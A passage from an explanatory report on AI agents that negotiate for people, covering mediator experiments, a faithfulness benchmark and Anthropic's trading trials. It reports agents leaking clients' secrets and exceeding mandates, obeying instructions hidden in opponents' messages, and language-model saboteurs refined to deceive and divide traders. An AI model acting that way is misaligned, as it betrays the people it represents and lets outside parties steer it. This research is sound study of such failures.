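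Another of their games shows how little a player may gain from a mediator that meets both constraints. Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but Player 2 can also give up its whole payoff so that Player 1 gets 5. When both players joined, the naive mediator usually chose this sacrifice because its total payoff of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. Player 2 learned to stay out, and both players ended up with about 1. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both players nearly always joined.

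On those terms, Player 1 averages about 3.2 and Player 2 about 1.2, so Player 1 gets more than nine-tenths of their combined gain over mutual defection. The best possible total, 4.5, requires an even mix, which would leave Player 2 with 1, the same as under mutual defection. No one had bribed the mediator; it favoured Player 1 because its designers had built it to maximise the total.

Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long agents had to stay once they joined. In a public goods game with three agents and ten turns, the constrained mediator achieved a reward of 0.478 when agents could leave after every turn and 0.986 when they had to join for the whole game. A longer commitment helps because joining has to benefit an agent only on average, so the mediator can have it take a loss on one turn for a larger gain later. But someone who discovers halfway through that the mediator is working against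 them can't leave.

### Language models in four dilemmas

Reinforcement learning agents practise one game until they play it well, whereas a language model usually has to read the rules of an unfamiliar bargain and decide what to do. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in this way, in what they believed was the first trial of a mediator with language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points. Stronger models have appeared since.

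The models played four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma described in the first section, and another was a public goods game like the one above, with three players and contributions multiplied by 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets that price minus $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, and this reasoning drives both prices down to $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but if the investor hands over the money and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

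Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, one at a time. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. With reputation, players meet new partners who can see their record. With contracts, players can agree to payments that depend on their moves. With mediation, each model first designs a mediator by listing the move the mediator will make for each possible number of players who delegate. The models vote on the designs, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

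Their Theorem 1 shows that all these mechanisms could work in principle. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, then under mediation or contracts the players can reach the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its plan at any stage of the game. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with full records, if another round is likely enough.

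For mediation, the proof generalises the design from the last section's prisoner's dilemma. If every player delegates, the mediator makes the better moves for them. Otherwise, it plays the old equilibrium for the players who delegated. Each player proposes this design and votes only for it, because each expects the others to ignore any other mediator.

This theorem covers asymmetric games, unlike the guarantee for symmetric games in the last section, so it applies to a bargain between a person and a company's agent. But it shows only that the players can all do better than in some existing equilibrium, and the improvement may be tiny for one of them.

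In the trials, the mechanisms were far from equally effective. The table shows average payoffs when every model played with every other.

| Game | All defect | All cooperate | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.56 | 8.83 | 8.67 |

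Averaged over the four games, the models with mediation got 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% when they had no mechanism. They got 80% with contracts, 59% with repetition, and 32% and 23% with two versions of reputation. Contracts did better than mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game, where the models with mediation got less than half of the possible gain.

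Some of the failures came from badly designed mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's designs were likely to fail in both of these games, Qwen3-30B's in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game. One of the sample prompts Tewolde and colleagues publish contains a mediator that makes the same move whether one or two players delegate. If such a mediator cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who doesn't delegate and defects gets 3, while the player who delegated gets 0.

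Other failures occurred when a good mediator was available but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not use it. Both often failed to delegate to the winning design, and GPT-4o sometimes worked out the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". With mediation, GPT-4o got only 24% of the possible gain, Qwen3-30B got 58%, GPT-5.2 got 76%, and the other three models got between 85% and 87%.

In the prisoner's dilemma with mediation, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 2 points, so Claude must sometimes have defected while its opponent cooperated. The mediator treated both models alike, so having a fair mediator available would not be enough to protect a person whose agent bargains as badly as GPT-4o did.

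Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. After 1,000 steps, the remaining population got 100% of the possible gain with mediation. Without a mechanism, the gain fell to 2%. This is good evidence that cooperation through a mediator can survive competition between self-interested agents. But the simulation reaches 100% by driving out models that use the mediator badly. GPT-4o would still have got only 25% against the final population.

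### A marketplace with saboteurs

None of the agents in these games was trying to make the mechanism fail. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, added agents whose purpose was to harm the others. They built a simulated market of 18 traders, all run by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and told each trader to care only about its own utility.

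The market has three goods, and each trader can produce only one of them. Each unit a trader produces lowers its payoff by 1, and each unit it consumes of the other two goods raises its payoff by 3. If it makes two units, swaps them for one of each of the other goods and consumes those, its payoff rises by 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. There is no money, and a fifth of all stock spoils between rounds, so traders have to keep bartering. A trader that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Traders can also send private messages to their neighbours and public ones to everybody.

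Under mediation, the traders propose and vote on a mediator before the market opens. The winning design states what the mediator will do if both sides of a trade delegate, and what it will do if only one does. The mediator can carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel the trade. Neither side can cheat if both delegate to the mediator.

Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. They added four saboteurs in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 agents. The saboteurs followed a fixed program and cheated in every trade. The table gives the average utility of an honest trader, added up over the rounds.

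| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Traders can cut links to cheats | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
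| Traders pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Honest traders earned 29% more with mediation than with communication alone. As more saboteurs arrived, honest traders' earnings rose with mediation but fell with communication alone. Traders used the mediator for 58% of their trades. There were fewer trades with mediation (8,330) than without it (12,563), so more trading does not explain the gain.

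Contracts did best in the trial by Tewolde and colleagues but came fifth in the market, probably because they worked differently. In the earlier trial, a signed contract changed the payoffs automatically. In the market, a trader could break a contract and pay a penalty of 6, and traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Negotiating a contract also took several steps, while using the mediator took one.

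Earnings were less equal under mediation than under the automatic regulator. Ng and Shen measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one trader earns everything. It was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under the regulator. The regulator might have been the better choice for someone worried about the worst-off trader, despite its lower total.

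In a second phase, Ng and Shen tried to break the market that used mediation. They replaced the fixed program with saboteurs that ran on DeepSeek-V3 and could write messages, and they revised the saboteurs' instructions five times. The sixth version was the most damaging. Its saboteurs cited real trades from the public record and added a suspicion that nobody could check, such as that a trusted partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Over 150 rounds, the saboteurs sent 1,099 messages meant to divide honest traders and made 766 attractive offers that they would not honour.

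Trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367 in the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived. Over the whole run, honest traders earned 1,350, 13.3% less than they earned against the simpler saboteurs. They still made a profit in every round, and Ng and Shen report that earnings usually recovered within 10 to 20 rounds of each new wave of saboteurs. They conclude that an attacker can weaken mediation without making it fail.

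That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if, under the strongest attack, honest traders do better with it than without it. They don't report testing the communication-only market against the sixth attack, so that comparison can't be made. Staying in profit is also an easy test, since honest traders made an overall profit in all eight conditions against the simpler saboteurs.

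Ng and Shen also ran each condition and each attack only once, as they acknowledge. Their first set of attack instructions raised honest traders' earnings by 14.0%. They suggest that the saboteurs accidentally helped the market by giving others more chances to trade. But chance could also produce a change of that size, and if it did, it could explain the 13.3% loss too. The 29% advantage over communication alone is more credible because it is larger and agrees with the results of Tewolde and colleagues, but that experiment also needs to be repeated.

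### What the trials leave untested

Neither of the two trials with language models used a language model as the mediator. The marketplace mediator was program code that chose from three actions, and the mediator in the trial by Tewolde and colleagues was a table that the players could read in advance. Neither mediator could be bribed, because it had nothing to gain, or deceived by the players' messages, because it did not read them. The trials therefore support fixed, published rules at least as much as they support a mediator that uses judgement.

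The marketplace saboteurs targeted the traders rather than the mediator, with one partial exception. The sixth set of instructions also told them to vote for mediators that would complete a trade even if only one side had delegated. Under such a rule, an honest trader who delegated would hand over its goods, and a saboteur could keep them without paying. But the traders voted only once, before the first round, and the saboteurs arrived 50 rounds later, so the instruction apparently could not take effect. Ng and Shen report no result for it. If the saboteurs had been there from the start, they might have voted in a bad mediator without having to deceive or bribe one.

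A direct test would use a language model as the mediator and let it read the traders' messages and settle disputed trades. Saboteurs could then lie to it or offer it a share of what they took. An experiment whose mediator is code that ignores messages can't show how a language model would respond, and attackers can manipulate language models that act as judges, as a later section explains.

The saboteurs also ran on the same model as the traders they attacked, so the marketplace does not show what a much more capable attacker could do. Tewolde and colleagues did pair strong models with weak ones, but they used only general-purpose models. They left agents built specially for such games to future work, though a company bargaining for large sums would probably use such an agent.

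All four trials measured success by what the players earned, so none tested whether a mediator protects outsiders such as the residents of the delivery street.

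## The case for a representative on the human's side

A neutral mediator can follow its rules perfectly and still leave a person with almost nothing. For example, the mediator that Ivanov and colleagues trained gave Player 1 more than nine-tenths of the gain from cooperation. This risk is the main reason to give each person, or the public as a whole, a representative with a duty of loyalty.

### What loyalty adds

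American law already imposes duties on anyone who acts for someone else. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, takes five of them from a standard summary of that law and applies them to AI agents that negotiate for people:

- Loyalty: the agent never accepts terms worse than its principal's limit.
- Obedience: it takes binding steps only within its authority, and asks before going further.
- Confidentiality: it keeps the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts secret.
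- Candour: it makes no false claims of fact on the principal's behalf.
- Diligence: it looks for other remedies when the other side stonewalls.

A mediator cannot owe both loyalty and confidentiality to each side, because loyalty to one would mean using what the other had told it in confidence. It avoids this conflict by promising each side less, usually only fair treatment. Someone who starts from a weak position can be treated fairly and still get a poor deal.

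A duty to one person also gives that person a standard for judging the agent. A resident who told her agent to accept no less than £140 a month can see that it has failed her if it accepts £100. If a mediator proposed £100, it could defend the figure as a reasonable compromise, and she would find it harder to tell whether the companies had captured the mediator.

But giving an agent a duty of loyalty does not make it loyal. The companies can try to bribe or deceive a representative too, and the firm that sells it may have interests of its own. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design and monetise such agents, and users to weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Users can easily see how much effort an agent saves, but not how well it bargains.

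### Why partisans may find out more

Two advocates for opposite causes may also uncover more facts than one neutral investigator who looks into both. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Dewatripont and Tirole argue that the advocates can be easier to motivate when rewards depend only on the final decision. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the city must decide whether to permit the night lorries, ban them, or allow them on two nights a week as a compromise. It will permit them if it sees only evidence of the companies' savings, and ban them if it sees only evidence of harm to the residents. If it sees both kinds of evidence or neither, it will choose the compromise. A search for either kind costs £1,000 and succeeds half the time.

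The city first hires a neutral investigator and offers a bonus for a clear decision (a permit or a ban). If the investigator makes one search, the city reaches a clear decision half the time. If the investigator makes both searches, the chance is still half, because two successes cancel out and lead to the compromise. The second search costs £1,000 and doesn't improve the investigator's chance of a bonus, so a larger bonus wouldn't encourage it. A bonus for the compromise would be worse, because the investigator could earn it without searching.

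Now suppose the residents and the companies each have an advocate. The residents' advocate earns a bonus for each step the decision moves in their favour, from a permit to the compromise or from the compromise to a ban. A successful search always moves the decision one step, whatever the other advocate has found, so any bonus above £2,000 a step makes the search worthwhile. The same is true for the companies' advocate, so the city gets both searches.

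The argument fails if the city can pay for evidence directly, because a neutral investigator then has a reason to make both searches. Developers may well be able to give an AI investigator the same incentive by rewarding thorough searches during training, regardless of what the city decides. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that would hurt their side.

Advocacy works badly when one side is much better at it. When the advocates are equally good, the city permits the lorries 25% of the time and bans them equally often. If the companies' advocate succeeds in three searches out of four and the residents' advocate in one out of four, the city permits the lorries 56% of the time and bans them 6% of the time.

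### One agent for a whole street

Loyalty is harder to define when an agent represents many people. Suppose the night lorries cost the 100 households on the delivery street a total of £14,000 a month. Eighty households sleep fairly well and lose £50 each, while the other 20 have small children or thin windows and lose £500 each. The companies offer every household £60.

The 80 households would each gain £10 and would vote to accept, while the other 20 would each lose £440. An agent that follows the majority takes the offer and leaves the street as a whole £8,000 a month worse off than with quiet nights. An agent that adds up everyone's gains and losses turns the offer down, and 80 of its 100 principals could then accuse it of disloyalty. It must also know how large the losses are, and each household has a reason to exaggerate.

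Sometimes there is no majority to follow. Suppose the companies offer a choice between quiet nights, cash and free soundproofing, and that the street divides into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Quiet | Soundproofing | Cash |
| Tenants | Cash | Quiet | Soundproofing |
| Owners | Soundproofing | Cash | Quiet |

Two groups out of three prefer quiet to soundproofing, two prefer soundproofing to cash, and two prefer cash to quiet. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the agent first asks the residents to choose between quiet and soundproofing, and then puts the winner against cash, cash wins. If it starts with soundproofing and cash, quiet wins. A company that wanted to pay cash would therefore only need to influence the order of the votes, even if every resident voted honestly.

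Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. Arrow's impossibility theorem covers every method that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Each such method either lets one person dictate the result, sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, or lets the group's choice between two options depend on how people rank a third.

If each household has its own agent, no single agent has to make these choices, but the 100 agents must then settle the same disagreements among themselves. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly between agents and resolve conflicting preferences. They also warn that an economy of AI agents could worsen inequality.

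In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that people can authorise their agents to make deals without getting any say in the rules that emerge from all those deals. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Someone harmed by the overall pattern of deals, but not by any single deal, would need a representative with public authority.

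### How faithfully current models represent one person

Liu built a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench to measure how well language models keep their duties to a single client. It has 1,764 scenarios, including refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales. In each one, a model bargains for a simulated client against a program that plays the other side.

The client gives the model a mandate with two thresholds. The model can accept a good enough offer on its own, must never accept one below the client's minimum, and must ask the client about anything in between. Some clients also require the model to ask before it shares certain documents. In 30% of the situations, the client tightens the limit partway through.

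The program makes concessions by fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent. It improves its offer if the model produces useful evidence, such as a receipt, or escalates the complaint. But if the model reveals the client's minimum, the program offers exactly that amount and no more. In one episode, an internet provider had offered a customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that she needed at least $145, and she got $145.

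Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the model reaches a deal within the mandate when one is possible, walks away when none is, and breaks no duty of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. A separate score rates the deal for the client, from 0 for a deal at the client's minimum to 1 for the best that a faithful agent could have reached. The table shows five of the 17 models and a simple program that Liu wrote to follow all the rules.

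| Agent | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Average deal score | Revealed the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following program | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 0.16 | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 0.16 | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 18% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 80% |

Most models respected the client's minimum but did not keep it secret. Fifteen of the 17 models accepted terms below it in no more than 6% of episodes. When Liu added a sentence revealing the minimum to the messages sent by the rule-following program, the program's score fell from 0.70 to 0. The same change lowered two language models' scores by about 0.3 each in cases where they had not already revealed the minimum and where they still reached a deal.

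A completed deal was poor evidence of good service. Of the 13,755 deals the models made, 48% involved a breach of at least one duty. In 29% of those, the client still got more than the minimum, so a client who looked only at the price would have had no reason to suspect a breach. Models also lost track of changing instructions. After a client tightened the limit, 13% of the deals met only the old one. Many models also obeyed instructions that the other side had hidden in its messages, which a later section covers.

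More capable models might do better. Liu tested only open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 120 billion parameters, and with reasoning switched off or set low. The opponent also exploited every leak. Current language models often fail to do that, but a company that paid for a specialised negotiating agent would presumably expect it to use whatever the other side leaked.

### Acting alone or asking first

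An agent that checked everything with its client would make fewer unauthorised deals but lose much of its speed. Zhu and colleagues tested how much control people want to keep and what they lose by keeping it. In their experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with an Advisor, one with a Coach and one with a Delegate, and could ignore the AI on any turn. All three AIs ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

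In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the highest possible total gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. The paper's abstract calls the Delegate's effect significant, but the evidence is weaker than that. If the Delegate had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after the paper's correction for three comparisons.

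People nevertheless preferred to stay in control. When asked what help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 21% no AI. This preference seems to have reduced their gains. In games with the Advisor, accepted trades produced an average joint gain of 3.20 when the AI had helped draft them and 2.68 when people proposed them alone. But people often changed or ignored the advice, and they had little time to consider it because the model used about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn. With longer deadlines, the Advisor might have done as well as the Delegate.

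One result suggests that personal representatives would not turn every bargain into a fight. Players who acted for themselves gained 21.6% more when others delegated, because the Delegates proposed trades that were better for both sides. However, all three players in a game had access to the same model, so the experiment does not show what happens to a person whose opponent has a better one.

### When the other side has a better agent

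Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval.

Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees later exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker model. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

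By measured outcomes, people represented by Haiku did worse than those represented by Opus, making about two fewer deals each. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less for the same item. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

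The employees rated the fairness of the deals before they learned which model had represented them. A rating of 4 on the 7-point scale meant that a deal was fair to both sides, while 1 and 7 meant that it was unfair to one or the other. The French technology site Clubic reports average ratings of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, so on average people thought the deals were almost perfectly balanced whichever model had made them.

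Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are worse off, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Of the 28 people who had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. This is too small a group to show whether people noticed no difference or whether most noticed one and preferred Opus.

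People are also likely to miss the difference because it is small relative to how much it varies. Anthropic's reported figures imply that the price gap between the two models varied by roughly $9 from item to item, so a person would have to sell about 25 items through both models before an average gap of $3.64 clearly stood out from chance. In an ordinary market, people sell each item only once, so they can't make this comparison.

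Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. According to Clubic, 201 people took part. Each talked to Claude for about five minutes and also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could compare the agent's ranking with the person's own. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would have produced 50%. The agents traded well with the information they had, and when the market fell short, the main cause was how little they knew about the people they represented.

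Anthropic repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. According to Clubic, some agents were told to be ruthless, while others were also told to help everyone leave with a book. Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, whereas agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on Haiku. The scores were based on Claude's ranking of the books, so they show that Opus was better at getting what Claude thought a person wanted. The benefit to the actual person may have been smaller.

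The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, they sometimes knowingly took a worse swap so that everyone would get something. That may be kind when trading second-hand books, but an agent with a strict duty of loyalty could do it only if its principal had agreed.

### Equal access, audits and minimum standards

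These experiments point to a serious objection to relying on representatives. A loyal agent that bargains badly will lose to a better one, and its principal may never find out. Supporters could propose giving everyone access to the same models, auditing the agents or setting minimum standards for them.

Equal access would remove the difference that Anthropic measured. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School told the Financial Times that AI agents could help people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator. She also warned that they could widen inequalities in bargaining power if well-off people get the best ones first. Prices already limit access, since OpenAI offers its "dots" agents only to subscribers on two of ChatGPT's paid plans, according to Clubic.

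Two agents running on the same model can still be unequal. A company can pay for more computing time or train an agent for one type of contract. It can also give its agent detailed records of its costs and alternatives, while a person's agent may have only what it learned in a five-minute conversation. In Project Swap, better information about the participants would probably have helped them more than better haggling.

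Audits could detect losses that individual clients miss. An auditor could replay a sample of negotiations with a stronger model representing the client and compare the results, much as Anthropic did by running the same market several times. The auditor could also check conduct with Liu's method, using a program to search the record of a negotiation for leaked limits and unauthorised deals. However, the auditor would need access to the clients' secrets and would usually find the problem only after the deal was binding, so an audit would help future clients more than the person who had already lost.

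A regulator could keep the worst agents out of the market by requiring each one to pass a test like SovereignNegotiation-Bench before it could sign contracts for people. The regulator would have to choose the pass mark carefully, since even the best of the 17 models fell short in a quarter of the episodes. Stricter instructions don't necessarily help. When Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, prompts designed to protect the client, it committed fewer breaches, but the share of episodes that ended in a deal dropped from 59% to 26%, and its rate of faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

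A minimum standard would also leave large differences among the agents that passed. Gemma-4-26B-A4B reached deals as often as Liu's rule-following program and was faithful in three-quarters of episodes, but its average deal was less than half as good for the client. A person whose agent met every legal duty could still lose steadily to a more skilful agent.

### Signed mandates

AI companies may write some of these standards themselves. In October 2026, Clubic and The Insider relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how its agents should negotiate. According to the newspaper's two unnamed sources, the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while staying fair to the other side. It was also considering when an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust the agent it faces. Anthropic declined to comment.

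One option under consideration was a document signed by the user that sets out what the agent may do. Clubic compares this to the mandate in French civil law, under which a person acting for another may not exceed the powers they were given. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Project Deal that no legal framework yet exists for AI models that make transactions on people's behalf.

A signed mandate would let the other side confirm that an agent had the authority to make a deal, and would give the user grounds to reject a deal that exceeded that authority. Software could enforce part of the mandate. Liu tested this on one model, and a program that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised deals. The program did not stop the model from revealing secrets, because it did not read the model's messages.

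The mandate could reveal the user's secrets. If it stated the lowest price she would accept, an opponent that read it could offer exactly that. The price limit would have to stay in a sealed part of the mandate, perhaps with an independent service to confirm whether a final deal met the limit. But an opponent that could submit one price after another would soon work out the limit, so the service would have to restrict the number of checks.

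Someone also has to sign the agent's mandate. A shopper can sign for herself, but the 100 households on the delivery street would first have to agree on what their agent may accept, or the city would have to decide for them.

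## The case for fixed rules instead of a mediator that judges

A representative needs discretion to bargain well, but that discretion also makes it worth bribing. One response is to use an arbiter that has no discretion and only applies fixed, published rules. Bribing it would be pointless, because it would produce the same result whatever anyone offered. The parties can also check its work by running the rules again on the same figures. The mediators in the two trials with language models already worked almost this way.

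Fixed rules can set the terms of a deal, let the parties do without a mediator, or decide which agents may take part.

### An arbiter in program code

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), written by the company's chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, describes a demonstration system that arbitrates purchases.

The buyer's side first records what she wants and the most she will pay, in a mandate that nobody can change later. Her AI agents may ask sellers about products and prices, but nothing said in those conversations is binding. To make a deal, an agent must ask the arbiter to open a negotiation. A program on the seller's side then submits a sealed bid with the lowest price the seller will accept. The seller's language model does not choose that number. The arbiter returns either an offer or "no agreement", and no money moves until the buyer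 approves.

Let S be the seller's floor, and let U be either the buyer's ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If S is no higher than U, the arbiter picks the price p that maximises

(U − p) × (p − S)

This is the product of the two sides' gains, and it is highest when p is halfway between U and S. Economists call this price the Nash bargaining solution with equal weights. In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000, so the price is $955. If the buyer's ceiling were $900, there would be no deal because it would be below the seller's floor.

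Hodjat doesn't let language models handle the numbers because he considers them too kind and trusting to set binding prices. That would prevent the unauthorised deals Liu found in his tests, but may not prevent the leaks. In Cognizant's example, the customer states her $1,000 budget in her request, and her agents then consult the travel sites. The arbiter never passes the figure on, but an agent could still reveal it by mistake.

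A seller can also do better by lying to the arbiter. If the seller in the example reports a floor of $980, the midpoint rises to $990. The seller's gain rises from $45 to $80, and the buyer's falls from $45 to $10. Cognizant acknowledges that its design has no safeguard against this. Banning agents from filling in the figures doesn't help, because the company that owns the seller's program can put a false floor into it.

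The lie is risky if the seller doesn't know the ceiling, since a reported floor of $1,010 would lose the sale. But the seller can work out the ceiling from the price, as Cognizant also concedes. If it reported $910 and got $955, the ceiling was 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000. If the same customer comes back with the same budget, the seller can safely report $980.

Buyers can use the same trick by requesting a room repeatedly, raising their maximum price slightly each time, until the arbiter reveals roughly the lowest price the hotel will accept. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), which describes a later demonstration with a fictional hotel, reports that the arbiter now restricts repeated negotiations over identical bookings. An agent might still learn something by asking about the next night instead. The company calls the arbiter a minimum viable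 implementation and has published the code so that others can improve it.

### Why a better formula would not solve the problem

A cleverer pricing rule could remove the reward for lying, but only at a cost. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule for a sale between one buyer and one seller can do all of the following:

- make honest reporting the best policy for each side if the other is honest;
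- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- run without money from outside;
- produce a deal whenever the buyer's ceiling is above the seller's floor.

The theorem assumes that each side cares only about its expected gain and knows its own limit but not the other's. The two limits must be independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges must also overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worth making. If everyone knew that the floor was below $920 and the ceiling above $940, the arbiter could set a price of $930 without asking either side to report its limit.

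To make lying pointless, an arbiter would have to let each side's report affect only whether the deal happens, not the price that side gets. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported floor, $910, and pay the seller the buyer's reported ceiling, $1,000. A seller that reported $980 would still get $1,000, so it would gain nothing by lying. But the arbiter would pay out $90 more than it took in, which is the whole gain from the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every rule with the other three properties runs at a loss on average.

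An arbiter without a subsidy therefore has to give up something else. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $900 and $1,000. If both sides were honest, the midpoint rule would produce an average gain of $16.67 per negotiation, counting those that end without a deal. If the arbiter instead announced a fixed price of $950 and asked each side to say yes or no, neither could gain by lying. But it would miss every deal in which both limits were on the same side of $950, and the average gain would fall to $12.50.

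With the midpoint rule and self-interested reports, the two sides' combined gain averages $14.06 in the standard equilibrium for this example. A seller with a floor of $910 reports about $932, and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 reports $975. The two exaggerations nearly cancel out, and the price is $953. Exaggeration does more damage when there is less to gain. If the floor is $940 and the ceiling is $960, the seller reports about $952 and the buyer about $948, so the arbiter finds no agreement. No rule that both sides are willing to use can beat the $14.06 average here without a subsidy.

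A person whose software always reports honestly does worse. Against an honest buyer, a seller with a floor of $910 would do best to report $940, and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 would then pay $970. This danger is realistic because a shopper asked for her maximum will probably give it, while a hotel chain can employ analysts to choose the floor it reports.

None of this is a reason to prefer a mediator that uses judgement, because the theorem also covers long conversations with such a mediator. As with communication equilibrium, honest reports to a suitable rule can achieve the same outcomes as those conversations. The theorem would not apply to a mediator that could find out the true limits for itself, but that mediator would need access to both sides' records.

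### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) showed that two players can do without a mediator that only recommends moves. They can draw the recommendations themselves by exchanging encrypted messages, so there is no mediator to bribe.

At the loading bay, an honest mediator draws from three outcomes: both players give way, only the firm does, or only the driver does. The firm's agent and an agent on the driver's phone could make the same draw in three steps:

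1. The firm's agent shuffles the three outcomes, encrypts each player's move separately, and sends the encrypted list to the driver's agent.
2. The driver's agent picks a line that it cannot read. It encrypts the firm's move on that line afresh, so that the firm cannot tell which line it came from, and sends it back.
3. The firm's agent decrypts its move. It then reveals the driver's moves for all three lines, still in shuffled order, and the driver's agent reads the one on the line it picked.

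Neither side can steer the draw, because the firm does not know which line the driver's agent chose, and the agent could not read the lines when it chose. Each side learns its own move, but learns no more about the other's move than it could have inferred from an honest mediator's advice.

A dishonest firm might fill all three lines with "firm insists, driver gives way", which is how the captured mediator cheated the driver earlier. To prevent this, the protocol requires each side to give a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the steps. Such a proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

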